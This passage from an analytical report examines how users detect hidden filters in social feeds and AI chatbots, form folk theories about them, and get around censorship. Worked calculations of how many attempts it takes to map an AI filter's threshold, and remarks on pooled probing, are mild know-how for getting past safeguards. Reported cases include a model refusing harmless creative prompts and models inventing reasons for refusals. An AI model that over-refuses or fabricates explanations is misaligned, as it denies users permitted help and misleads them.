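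Eslami and colleagues concluded that people need active engagement to learn about an algorithm without outside information. That is plausible, but 40 interviews can't establish cause and effect. People who are curious about a website may both change its settings and wonder what it hides. Still, years of seeing a filtered feed did surprisingly little by themselves to reveal the filter. Someone who doesn't know about a filter has no reason to look for a way around it.

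People can also know that a filter exists without noticing it in a particular case. The 15 aware participants knew that Facebook hid posts, but many were still dissatisfied when they saw which ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, around half of American adults on Facebook say they don't understand why some posts appear in their feed and others don't.

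The Facebook figures don't transfer directly to chatbots. A news feed filters everyone all the time, and anyone can still find the missing posts on friends' pages. A chatbot's hidden filter may act on only a few requests in a thousand, and the answer the user would otherwise have received doesn't exist anywhere. Both differences should make a chatbot's filter harder to notice. But people have had another decade to get used to software selecting what they see, so fewer may be as unsuspecting as the 2015 participants.

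The experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) is a closer match to a hidden filter in an AI product, although they designed it to answer a different question. They showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to recreate it by describing it to an image generator. Everyone made at least ten attempts and received $4, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with its standard prompt rewriting, in which the language model GPT-4 silently reworded prompts. For the DALL-E 3 group without rewriting, they added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the words alone.

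Rewriting users' prompts removed 58% of the benefit of the better model. On a scale of similarity to the target picture, DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 without the rewriting and by only 0.0069 with it. GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the person's meaning. The true loss may be even larger, because GPT-4 also altered 59% of the prompts in the comparison group, despite a hidden instruction not to.

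But this loss was tiny in any single picture. The full gain of 0.0164 was about 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), and the 0.0095 lost to rewriting was about 0.11. The same description also produces a different picture each time, so a participant who saw ten disappointing pictures had no way of knowing that the eleventh would have been slightly better with their own words. Jahani and colleagues told nobody about the rewriting and do not report asking whether anyone noticed it, so the experiment shows that the harm would have been easy to miss, but not how many people missed it.

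Researchers sometimes look at users' behaviour instead of asking them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 members each. In the second trial, a classifier scored new posts and comments for toxicity, and Nextdoor hid the highest-scoring ones from half of the members. Those members saw 95% fewer offensive posts. Over the next 60 days, they visited, read and posted about as much as the other half.

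Grüning and Katsaros describe users as unaware of such filtering, but they didn't measure awareness. The comment filter came with a visible switch for showing all comments, which members in the first trial used in under 1% of the cases where it appeared. They may have overlooked it or been happy without the comments. There was also very little to notice, since only about one in every 1,700 posts viewed by members with unfiltered feeds in the second trial was offensive. A chatbot user who doesn't get an answer to their question loses something they wanted, so they have a much better reason to become suspicious.

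None of these studies asked chatbot users whether they had noticed a filter. Researchers could test whether users notice by turning a filter on for a random half of them and asking everyone whether they thought one had acted. The researchers would need the unfiltered half's answers to count false alarms.

### When people suspect a filter

Social media users call it shadowbanning when a platform hides their posts or shows them to fewer people without telling them. In 2022 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, surveyed more than 1,000 social media users in the United States. Its researcher reported in Nicholas (2022), *Shadowbanning*, that nearly one in ten believed it had happened to them (9.2%, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*). People most often attributed this to their political views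 (39%) or their position on social issues (29%).

Some of the 9.2% who suspected they had been shadowbanned were right and others were wrong, but the survey couldn't separate them because platforms rarely disclose what they did to a given account. The other 90.8% must also include some people whose posts a platform had quietly hidden. So the true share of shadowbanned users could be higher or lower than 9.2%.

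More recent evidence has the same problem and a less representative sample. Thomas (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, describes reports of shadowbanning from people who post about abortion. These people had answered a call from the Stop Censoring Abortion campaign, so those with a complaint were much more likely to take part.

Some of the best-known accusations may have been false alarms. Twitter's search box once stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, and conservatives accused the company of shadowbanning them. Twitter said a bug had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum. When views of videos tagged #BlackLivesMatter fell sharply on TikTok, activists made the same accusation, and TikTok blamed a technical glitch. Both explanations come from the accused companies, so they aren't conclusive.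 But users could see only that their own side had lost visibility, not whether others had too.

Creators usually diagnose a shadowban by making comparisons. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that in the CDT survey, 44% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned pointed to a drop in likes, views or other engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account. To find out how far such comparisons can go wrong, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour in April 2026. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three American and international political topics.

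Pooling the hourly counts and comparing the two sides produced what looked like overwhelming evidence of suppression. On Israel and Palestine, the probability of seeing such a large gap by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But giving each account a single value made the gap disappear on all three topics.

The pooled result was so extreme because a video's view count barely changes from one hour to the next. The 173,050 hourly records on the relevant topics contained about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay also shuffled the political labels at random, which removed any real difference between the sides. The pooled method still found a difference 95% of the time, while the comparison by account found one about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

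The pro-Palestinian accounts also had more followers and posted mostly in Arabic, which affects how many views a video gets per follower. The study rules out moderate or large suppression of one side among the accounts it followed, but a smaller effect remains possible. It also can't show that any particular creator's suspicion was wrong.

Chatbot users make similar comparisons and can make the same kinds of mistake. Usage limits and connection errors that happen to follow a sensitive question can look like censorship, as the tests of Chinese chatbots showed. Comparing answers across languages can also mislead. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links this pattern to government-controlled media in the training data. A user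 who noticed the friendlier answers in Chinese could correctly suspect the Chinese government's influence but mistakenly attribute it to a filter.

Real filters can also be so inconsistent that users mistake them for glitches. When Jahani and colleagues resubmitted their participants' prompts to the image generators, some triggered OpenAI's safety system. The researchers retried these up to 50 times and still had to drop 305 that didn't produce enough images. A user whose request fails once and works on the next try will probably forget about it, even if a filter caused the failure.

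### How many attempts would a careful user need?

Suppose a programmer suspects that a service gives weaker help with one kind of work, such as training AI models, and tests this by counting how often the service succeeds at that work and at ordinary tasks. How many tasks of each kind does the test need?

The answer depends on how often the programmer is willing to be wrong. By the usual convention, a test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance) and should find a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time (80% power). In the terms used above, these are a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p, the number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

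n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.2² = 0.04, so the programmer needs about 82 tasks in each group. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the top is about 2.73 and the bottom is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the programmer needs about 1,100 in each group. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

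A programmer who runs ten tasks of each kind per day would need about nine days to detect the larger fall and nearly four months to detect the smaller one. By then the company may well have updated the model or replaced the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable. Even a small effect can matter to a heavy user. A five-point fall means about 50 extra failures over 1,000 suspect tasks, and the programmer would still need more data to detect it.

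These numbers assume that each attempt gives the programmer new information. Ten attempts at the same question don't count as ten tasks, much as hourly view counts didn't count as separate videos. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per task and r is how strongly the results of repeated attempts agree, from 0 to 1. With ten attempts per task and r = 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, so the 82 attempts in each group become about 450. The programmer should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing produces more false alarms.

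More attempts don't make the comparison fair if the suspect tasks are harder than the ordinary ones, as they often are. Research on training AI models is difficult, and the model may fail at it more often even without a filter. The programmer could measure a fall in success rate from 80% to 60% very precisely and still not know whether the service had weakened its answers. To find out, they would need tasks of equal difficulty, or results on the same tasks from a version they knew was unfiltered.

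If 1,000 users each ran a fair test on a service with no filter, about 50 would find a statistically significant difference, and about 25 of those would find that the suspect tasks came out worse. Those 25 would have real data and a good reason to post it. Users could learn much more by pooling their results. With ten tasks of each kind per person, 110 people would have enough data to detect even the five-point fall. But they would have to include everyone who ran the test, and a forum thread mostly attracts people who think they found something.

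## How do users work out where the limits are?

When a chatbot gives a surprising result, most users guess at the reason, compare the result with something similar and ask whether others have seen the same thing. Hardly anyone would run 82 pairs of tasks to find out whether the chatbot gives weaker answers on one subject. The explanation users arrive at is a folk theory, and most of the research on how people form these theories is about social media.

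### From a surprise to a theory

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues asked 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram how the platform decided who saw their posts. Each participant arranged cards showing the factors they thought mattered, such as likes or the time of posting. The interviewers then offered more cards showing factors from earlier research and watched whether the participant changed the arrangement.

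Of the 28 participants, 25 had drawn on the platform itself, noticing whose posts kept appearing, what was missing and how their own posts did. Half of the participants also used outside sources, mainly friends and articles. One student posted Instagram photos of their new life in America for friends in India, but the photos got little attention. While searching for news of a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags. They changed how they used hashtags, got more attention from the people they wanted to reach, and now believe that hashtags largely decide who sees a photo. This belief may be wrong, but people judge a folk theory by its usefulness, and DeVito and colleagues call one like this "good enough".

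Seventeen of the 28 participants changed their theories when they met new information. Eight defended theirs, and the researchers couldn't classify the other three. Those who defended their theories tended to rely on what they saw on the platform, with little input from other people. This is risky because a hidden filter controls part of what each user sees. The participants were all aged 19 to 25 and came from in and around one American university, so the proportions may differ among other users.

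People have a stronger reason to theorise when a platform removes something they posted. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people from racial, sexual or gender minorities who had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disputed. The interviewees generally trusted their own theories more than the platform's written rules, which many found unclear or unevenly enforced. After Instagram removed her swimsuit selfie, one woman noticed that adverts with more scantily dressed models stayed up. She concluded that Instagram allows "lewd" pictures if a company pays for them.

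Some participants built new theories out of old ones. A TikTok user believed that the platform removed videos from small accounts more readily than from large ones, and that large accounts mostly belonged to white people. From these beliefs and the removals they had seen, the user concluded that TikTok favours white creators. Mayworm and colleagues found that new theories strengthened people's low opinion of a platform, which then led them to form further theories. Combining beliefs like this should make people less certain, though, because someone who is 70% sure of each of two independent claims should be only 49% sure that both are true.

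Different users often arrive at similar theories. Nadia Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*. The users believed that the algorithm suppresses content connected with race, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity or political causes, which the researchers named the Identity Strainer Theory. Interviews can't establish whether users agreed because they saw the same suppression or because they heard the same explanation from one another.

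### What AI users believe about filters

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) is a study of 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The posts date from October 2024 or earlier and are mostly about people's attempts to make stories and pictures.

Many users believed that the tools had a list of banned words. One who had asked for a portrait decided that the tool banned "headshot" because of its violent meaning. Others thought the blocks were random. Another user suspected that ChatGPT treated people according to their past behaviour, because it kept refusing friends who "constantly try to break it" but allowed 95% of the user's own attempts. Someone who could use other famous names in an image request, but not Elon Musk's, suspected the developers of personal bias.

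The same result often fits several theories about how a filter works. One user requested pictures of two comic-book weddings, and the tool blocked one and drew the other. A list of banned names that included the blocked couple would explain this, but so would chance, or a classifier that scored the two requests slightly differently.

Unlike news feed users, chatbot users can ask the system for its reasons. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tried this and got explanations that made no sense. When a classifier outside the model blocks a request, the model may have no information about why, and it can make up a plausible reason from the request's wording. But when one user asked about a blocked pencil sketch of a fox, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know.

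Users may still have to guess where the limit is when a system gives an official reason for refusing. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and several repeat attempts got the same result. A writer can tell from that label which filter blocked the prompt, but not what in the prompt triggered it.

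Users discuss such puzzles on forums. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about relationships with AI companions, found complaints about filters and policies in nine communities. Reports on forums can contradict each other. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes a user of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, who said that the filter had started blocking even cuddling and kissing "within the past few days". Other users described explicit scenes that the filter had let through. Both reports could be accurate for those users' own chats, but a newcomer might conclude from them either that the filter is strict or that it is loose.

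Readers may also doubt that the reports are real. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, studied 254 comments on 41 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some commenters called the moderation inconsistent or opaque, and others exchanged ideas about how it worked. But some suspected that other commenters were bots. If so, matching reports might not come from different people.

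### Which theories turned out to be right?

Users are often right that something is happening, but their explanations of how it happens are often wrong or at least unproven. In the study by Mayworm and colleagues, a nonbinary participant whose topless selfie had been removed from Instagram believed that the nudity policy itself discriminated against trans and nonbinary people. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions by Instagram's owner Meta, later overturned the removal of two posts by trans and nonbinary users and recommended that Meta clarify the policy to avoid imposing discriminatory views of the body. The Board's response supports the participant's belief about the policy, but not their further theory about the identities of the people who wrote it.

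ChatGPT users who believed that the service was overriding their choice of model were also right, as OpenAI confirmed in September 2025. The complaint came back after the release of GPT-5.1, when a Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) wrote that ChatGPT "uses whatever it feels like". The router that overrides users' choices does follow rules, but users can't see them.

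Reddit users commonly suspect that moderators remove any comment that mentions moderators. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained 60 classifiers to predict moderation decisions in Reddit communities, then gave each one 50 invented sentences that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Sixteen classifiers flagged all 50. Real comments containing the word "mod" also had high removal rates. The suspicion is probably right about some communities and not others, though the paper cautions that the invented sentences may have been unnatural input for the classifiers.

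According to Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge*, the AI researcher Marc Faddoul tested his own theory about TikTok in 2020 and found that it tended to recommend accounts whose profile pictures matched the race, age or facial features of people he already followed. The same pattern would appear if TikTok recommended accounts with many followers in common and people tended to follow others who look alike, so it doesn't prove that TikTok analyses faces.

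Users of AI writing tools made a clearer mistake about the mechanism. Many complained that moderation made their stories bland and cheerful, but *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* attributes the tone mainly to the models' training. The users were right that something was making their stories duller, but complaining about the filter wouldn't have fixed it.

A theory can also become true later. The user who thought ChatGPT judged people by their history was guessing in 2024 or earlier. By 2026, OpenAI openly described account-level checks for cybersecurity, but this doesn't show that the guess was right when the user made it.

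### Why wrong theories last

A useless rule can look successful for a long time. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts at random, and a user who loses one blames a particular word. The user stops using the word, and the chance that the next ten posts all survive is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A user who stops using a word they suspect is filtered, and then sees ten posts stay up, would probably take this as confirmation, even if the word made no difference. Unless they use the word again, they will never see evidence that it was harmless.

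The company could correct the mistake, but it often says very little. In the Reddit study, none of the image generators that seemed to block particular words published a list of them. Other people offer explanations instead. In *How It Actually Works*, MacDonald (2023) describes self-styled experts who make YouTube videos about the site's algorithm, although their knowledge is largely speculative. MacDonald argues that these videos are economically useful to YouTube, partly because they teach creators how to format their content. If so, YouTube has little reason to contradict the experts.

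Confirmation from a friend can also be weaker evidence than it seems. A participant in the 2018 interviews suspected that likes and comments shaped the Facebook feed, and became confident when their boyfriend said the same. He had got the idea from a Reddit post, so the participant had gained only one more source of unknown quality, though it felt like independent support from someone they trusted.

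People may also be less likely to question a simple theory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to draw how their data moved when they booked a hotel through a chatbot. Participants drew a simpler picture of ChatGPT, which used another company's booking service, than of Gemini, which used Google's own. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, although it involved an extra company. The study was about privacy, but someone with a simple picture of a filter might also see little reason to investigate it.

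Users' theories can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that 69.8% of refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited text length as a reason, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. A user who learned from GPT-4.1 that long texts cause refusals would have the wrong explanation for nearly all of GPT-5's.

An AI system's behavior can change without a new model name. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92 on the same prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later the scores were all between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version. The average score through the programming interface was 24.8 both times. A web user and a developer who compared notes would have disagreed about how Grok behaved, even though each was right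 about the version they used.

Users may mistake a change in a platform's visible features for a change in its algorithm. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks. All of them noticed changes to visible features, and all but three noticed an algorithm change. But when DeVito asked specifically about algorithms, nearly half of the changes they listed were to features.

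Users of Mistral's chatbot could easily have made this mistake in September 2026. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers were repeatedly asking the chatbot to judge political actions when Mistral moved their account to a new interface. Its comments became three to four times longer, its scores became milder, and its stated confidence fell by about a point. The most obvious sign of the move on the screen was that incognito mode was now called "Temporary chat".

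### How many attempts does it take to find a boundary?

A simple model shows how much harder it is to learn about a filter that gives no clear signal. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a fixed threshold. Suppose also that a user can choose the score of each request and always gets a clear yes or no. The user starts at 50. If the request passes, the threshold is higher, and if the filter blocks it, the threshold is lower. Each trial halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after n trials its width is

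100 ÷ 2ⁿ.

Six trials narrow the range containing the threshold to about 1.6 points, and a seventh narrows it to about 0.8 points, less than 1% of the scale.

Now suppose the filter answers everything, but above the threshold it quietly lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. One bad answer tells the user almost nothing, because a fifth of unfiltered answers fail too. At each of the seven points, the user has to measure a success rate and compare it with the normal one. By the earlier calculation, this takes about 82 attempts per point, plus 82 to establish a baseline that the user can reuse:

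7 × 82 + 82 = 656.

Even 656 attempts would often give the wrong result. Each comparison misses a real fall in quality 20% of the time, and wrongly finds one 2.5% of the time (half of the 5% false alarms). A single mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and it can't recover. If four of the seven points lie above the threshold and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is

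0.8⁴ × 0.975³ ≈ 38%.

To be right 95% of the time overall, the user could limit the chance of error at each point to about 0.7%, a seventh of 5%. The user would then replace both 1.96 and 0.84 in the earlier formula with 2.45. This raises the number of attempts per point to about 246 and the total, including the baseline, to nearly 2,000.

Randomness in visible blocks adds much less work. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) reports that Gemini refused some requests to generate lawful images and accepted identical ones on another try. Suppose a filter visibly blocks half of the requests above its threshold and none below it. A single block then shows that a request is above the threshold, and a request above the threshold would pass eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time. The user needs at most 7 × 8 = 56 attempts. When the filter is silent, most of the work is judging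 whether an answer is worse than it should have been.

### Real filters have no single threshold

A real classifier responds to many features of a text at once, so a rule such as "it blocks this word" can hold in one sentence and fail in the next. With two features, the boundary is a line across a surface. To trace it at 1% resolution, a user might repeat the seven-trial search at 100 values of the second feature, which takes 700 trials. A third feature raises the number to 70,000. A smooth boundary would take fewer trials, and most people care only about the small part near their own question.

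The limits are even harder to find because the Fable classifiers also read memory, files and search results, so two people who type the same sentence may not be testing the same input. Users also can't freely choose a risk score, because the company doesn't reveal the scores.

The boundary can also move while a user is searching for it. At ten attempts a day, 656 attempts take 66 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and retrained its biology classifier in August, so a user who started on the release date might have finished around the time the retraining made the result obsolete.

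Users sometimes change the limit by testing it. Under the account-wide checks that OpenAI described in June 2026, a user who kept asking borderline questions might be seeing the service's reaction to those repeated questions and mistake it for the ordinary rule.

### Pooling helps organised groups most

If 82 people shared the 656 attempts, each would make eight, one at each of the seven points and one for the baseline. That is one more than a lone user needs when the filter's blocks are visible. When the blocks are hidden, a lone user needs about 94 times as many attempts as when they are visible. The more reliable search would also take eight attempts each if 246 people shared it.

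Users can find a filter's limits by pooling their results only if they all face the same filter, try comparable tasks and report every result. Forum users have different accounts and product versions, so a thousand complaints can show that a problem exists without showing where the limits are. A group with a common plan and complete records can learn far more from fewer attempts, whether its members are researchers or people who want to misuse the service.

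Honest users acting alone lack the numbers to organise and have little reason to. The woman with flu wants to know about her tablets and has no use for knowing where a threshold is. Even a few repeat attempts can be too many. One ChatGPT user in the Reddit study complained about having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which used up much of the user's message allowance. If repeated attempts lead to penalties, an honest user also risks losing their only account.

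Researchers can help users find some of the limits by publishing their own test results. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* presents a system that tests chatbots at regular intervals and has detected changes in refusals that companies did not announce. Users can compare their own experience with records like these without running hundreds of tests. But the system tracks refusals, so it could miss a filter that quietly makes some answers worse without blocking any.

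## Who gets around a filter, and who does not try?

Users who know roughly where a filter acts still have to decide whether getting past it is worth the trouble. Most of the evidence comes from China. People there can get through the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), a program that sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, but few do. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that people need three things to withstand online censorship: awareness of it, an incentive to look for the missing information, and the resources to reach it.

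The same conditions apply to the woman with flu. She has to realise that the answer left out the number she wanted, care enough to ask again, and have another way to ask or somewhere else to look.

### Knowing about the block

Roberts's book *Censored* (2018) draws on a 2015 survey of city dwellers in China. Only 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the Great Firewall existed and that there were ways around it. Just 5% of everyone surveyed had ever got past it. The share of respondents who knew was

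0.60 × 0.52 ≈ 31%,

so only about 5 ÷ 31 ≈ 16% of the people who knew had ever done it. Ignorance of the Firewall therefore explains why many people never tried, but five in six of those who did know had never got past it either.

The survey asked these people why they did not get around the filter. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) reports that many had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome. Very few said they were afraid. Roberts compares this kind of censorship to a tax, because it makes information take more time or money to get without putting it out of reach.

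People make more effort when they can see the block. *Censored* describes an experiment in which some participants saw a simulated block page when they tried to read an article online. They were more likely than the others to keep trying to read about the topic. A second study compared pairs of similar social media posts by similar users, where censors had removed only one post in each pair. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to continue writing about the subject. This is weaker evidence, since the censors may have picked out people who were going to continue anyway. The first study was a true experiment, but clicking on another article takes much less effort than installing a VPN.

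Roberts told The Monkey Cage, in *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), that visible censorship shows people that the government has something to hide, which can draw them towards what is hidden. When a chatbot openly refuses, users can also see that something is missing, although they may believe the company has a good reason. A vague answer that omits the key fact gives them much less to react to.

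### Wanting what is behind it

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when people know about censorship and have an easy way around it. In 2015, they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, more than 99% of whom knew that China censors the internet. They set aside those who already used a tool to get past the Firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

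Only 53% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. This wasn't simply because they ignored the researchers' messages, since Chen and Yang also gave 100 students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Of the students who used the tool regularly, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Fear is an unlikely explanation, because the students knew the tool logged their browsing and many still used it to visit blocked pornographic sites.

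Chen and Yang also encouraged a random group of students to read foreign news. For the first two months they sent newsletters describing foreign news sites, which had little effect on how much foreign news the students read. Then they offered $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes, with the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had the tool and received this encouragement went from reading almost none of the paper to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week.

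These students kept reading the newspaper after the payments ended at four months. Over the remaining 14 months, they spent about 4.4 minutes a week more on it than students who had received only the tool. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, 52% were still interested in paying for a way around the Firewall when the free subscription ran out.

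Chen and Yang argue that the students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news until they read some. The students' own ratings fit this explanation, since those who took the quizzes came to value foreign news more and trust domestic news less. Reading foreign news may also have become a habit, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations. Most of the students attended one of China's top universities, so other people may have had even less interest in foreign news, or more trouble using the tool.

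If Chen and Yang are right, a filter can reduce demand for the information it hides. A student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo and reads that he was a Japanese scientist has no reason to look further, even with a VPN installed. Similarly, an AI user who has only received vague answers on a subject may assume there is little more to know.

### When a block interrupts a habit

People already know the value of a service they use every day, so suddenly blocking it can give them the incentive that Chen and Yang had to pay for. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. William Hobbs and Roberts studied what users did next, and they discuss the study in an interview with the Open Technology Fund.

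Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China during September and October. Once China blocked Instagram, posting from there required a tool such as a VPN, so anyone still posting had found a way past the block. The average number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, which was 53% of the earlier level. They roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got past the Firewall to keep using Instagram.

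Many of these users must have been new to evading censorship. One VPN app went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the 6th overnight. The number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. There was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where Twitter was available and the protests were taking place, so interest in the protests alone can't explain the rise.

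The newcomers had mostly come for entertainment. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to artists, entertainers or athletes, and only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users. But by their second day, they were mentioning it about as often as everyone else. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Firewall blocked, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose sharply. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people learn to get past a block to keep something they enjoy and then come across other things that were hidden from them.

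The political effect on each newcomer was modest. Hobbs and Roberts looked at who was discussing Liu Xiaobo's death on Twitter three years after the Instagram block. About three times as many of these people had joined in the week after the block as in a normal week. But sign-ups overall had risen about sixfold, so each newcomer was only about half as likely as a typical new user to take part.

The block also did much of what the government presumably wanted, since nearly half of Instagram's users stopped posting. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the risk of punishment is low. The counts of Instagram and Twitter users include only people who chose to share their location, and those people may differ from other users. But the app rankings and Wikipedia page views, which don't rely on shared locations, rose at the same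 time.

ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025 met at least two of these conditions. It suddenly interrupted conversations with GPT-4o, and the people attached to that model didn't regard its successor as a replacement. This may help explain why they investigated the switch so closely. However, a gateway effect is less likely with an AI filter than with website blocking, unless the user finds a method that works across many subjects. A VPN opens every blocked website at once, while a wording that gets one personal question answered may not work for the next.

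### When people urgently need information

The COVID-19 outbreak gave people in China more reason to get around censorship, even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the lockdown that began in Wuhan on January 23, 2020. The number of people tweeting in Chinese from mainland locations rose by 40% immediately afterwards and stayed about 10% higher in the longer term. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level a month later.

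People in lockdown had more free time and were more likely to be bored, so they might have come to Twitter for amusement. To check this, Chang and colleagues compared the accounts chosen by new followers from the mainland and from Hong Kong. International news agencies, citizen journalists and activists gained disproportionately many mainland followers, while entertainers gained slightly fewer than expected. About nine in ten new followers of the political accounts still followed such accounts a year later.

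The newcomers also read about subjects other than the virus. Views of Chinese Wikipedia pages about the country's past leaders rose by 42% relative to the rest of the site. Views of the equivalent pages fell in relative terms in Persian and Russian, the languages of two authoritarian countries where Wikipedia was not blocked. Wikipedia's figures record readers' language but not their country, so the Chinese figures certainly include some readers living outside China.

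Chang and colleagues estimate that the crisis brought about 320,000 new users in China to Twitter. That was a large increase relative to Twitter's small Chinese audience, but it was fewer than 1 in 2,000 of China's internet users. Very few people started going to this much trouble to use Twitter, even during a frightening epidemic.

The woman with flu also has an urgent need, so she is more likely to try again than someone who asks the same question out of curiosity. If she still gets no answer, the block does her more harm.

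### Who has the means

In the surveys that Roberts described to the commission, people who got past the Firewall were younger, richer and better educated than those who didn't. They were also more likely to have travelled abroad or to work for a foreign company. Roberts therefore calls the Firewall a regressive tax, meaning that it most burdens the people with the fewest resources.

Getting past an AI filter takes time, spare messages and some skill with words, even if it costs no money. The Codex subscriber who discovered the switch to an older model could read technical logs and paid for OpenAI's Pro plan. Someone writing in a second language, or with a low daily message limit, has fewer chances to explain a harmless request. AI filters also seem likely to have a greater effect on people with fewer resources, but nobody has tested this with the public chat logs that researchers use, because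 the logs don't record users' income or education.

### Changing the words

A VPN doesn't help when a platform removes or hides particular words within its own service, but users can express the same meaning in different words. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied this in 2016 among Instagram communities that promoted eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of the communities' hashtags and added warnings to others.

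Chancellor and colleagues studied about 2.5 million posts and found that users had replaced moderated hashtags with altered spellings, which became more complex over time. The communities that used these spellings showed 15 to 30% more participation and support than before, and their posts carried more tags expressing self-harm and vulnerability.

It is tempting to conclude that moderation made these communities larger and sicker, but a change in who stayed could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose that 1,000 people post under a hashtag and 200 of them are severely ill. The platform blocks it, and 100 of the 800 milder cases and 150 of the 200 severe cases move to a new spelling. The share of severe cases rises from

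200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% to 150 ÷ 250 = 60%,

although there are fewer severe cases than before and nobody has become more ill. Those who stay are also likely to be the most committed, so they may comment more on each other's posts.

The study shows that the communities survived the moderation and that the content that remained was more severe. It can't show how much such content there would have been without moderation, or what happened to the people who left. A newcomer who finds the remaining group could be worse off than one who arrived before the moderation, because a larger share of what they see is dangerous.

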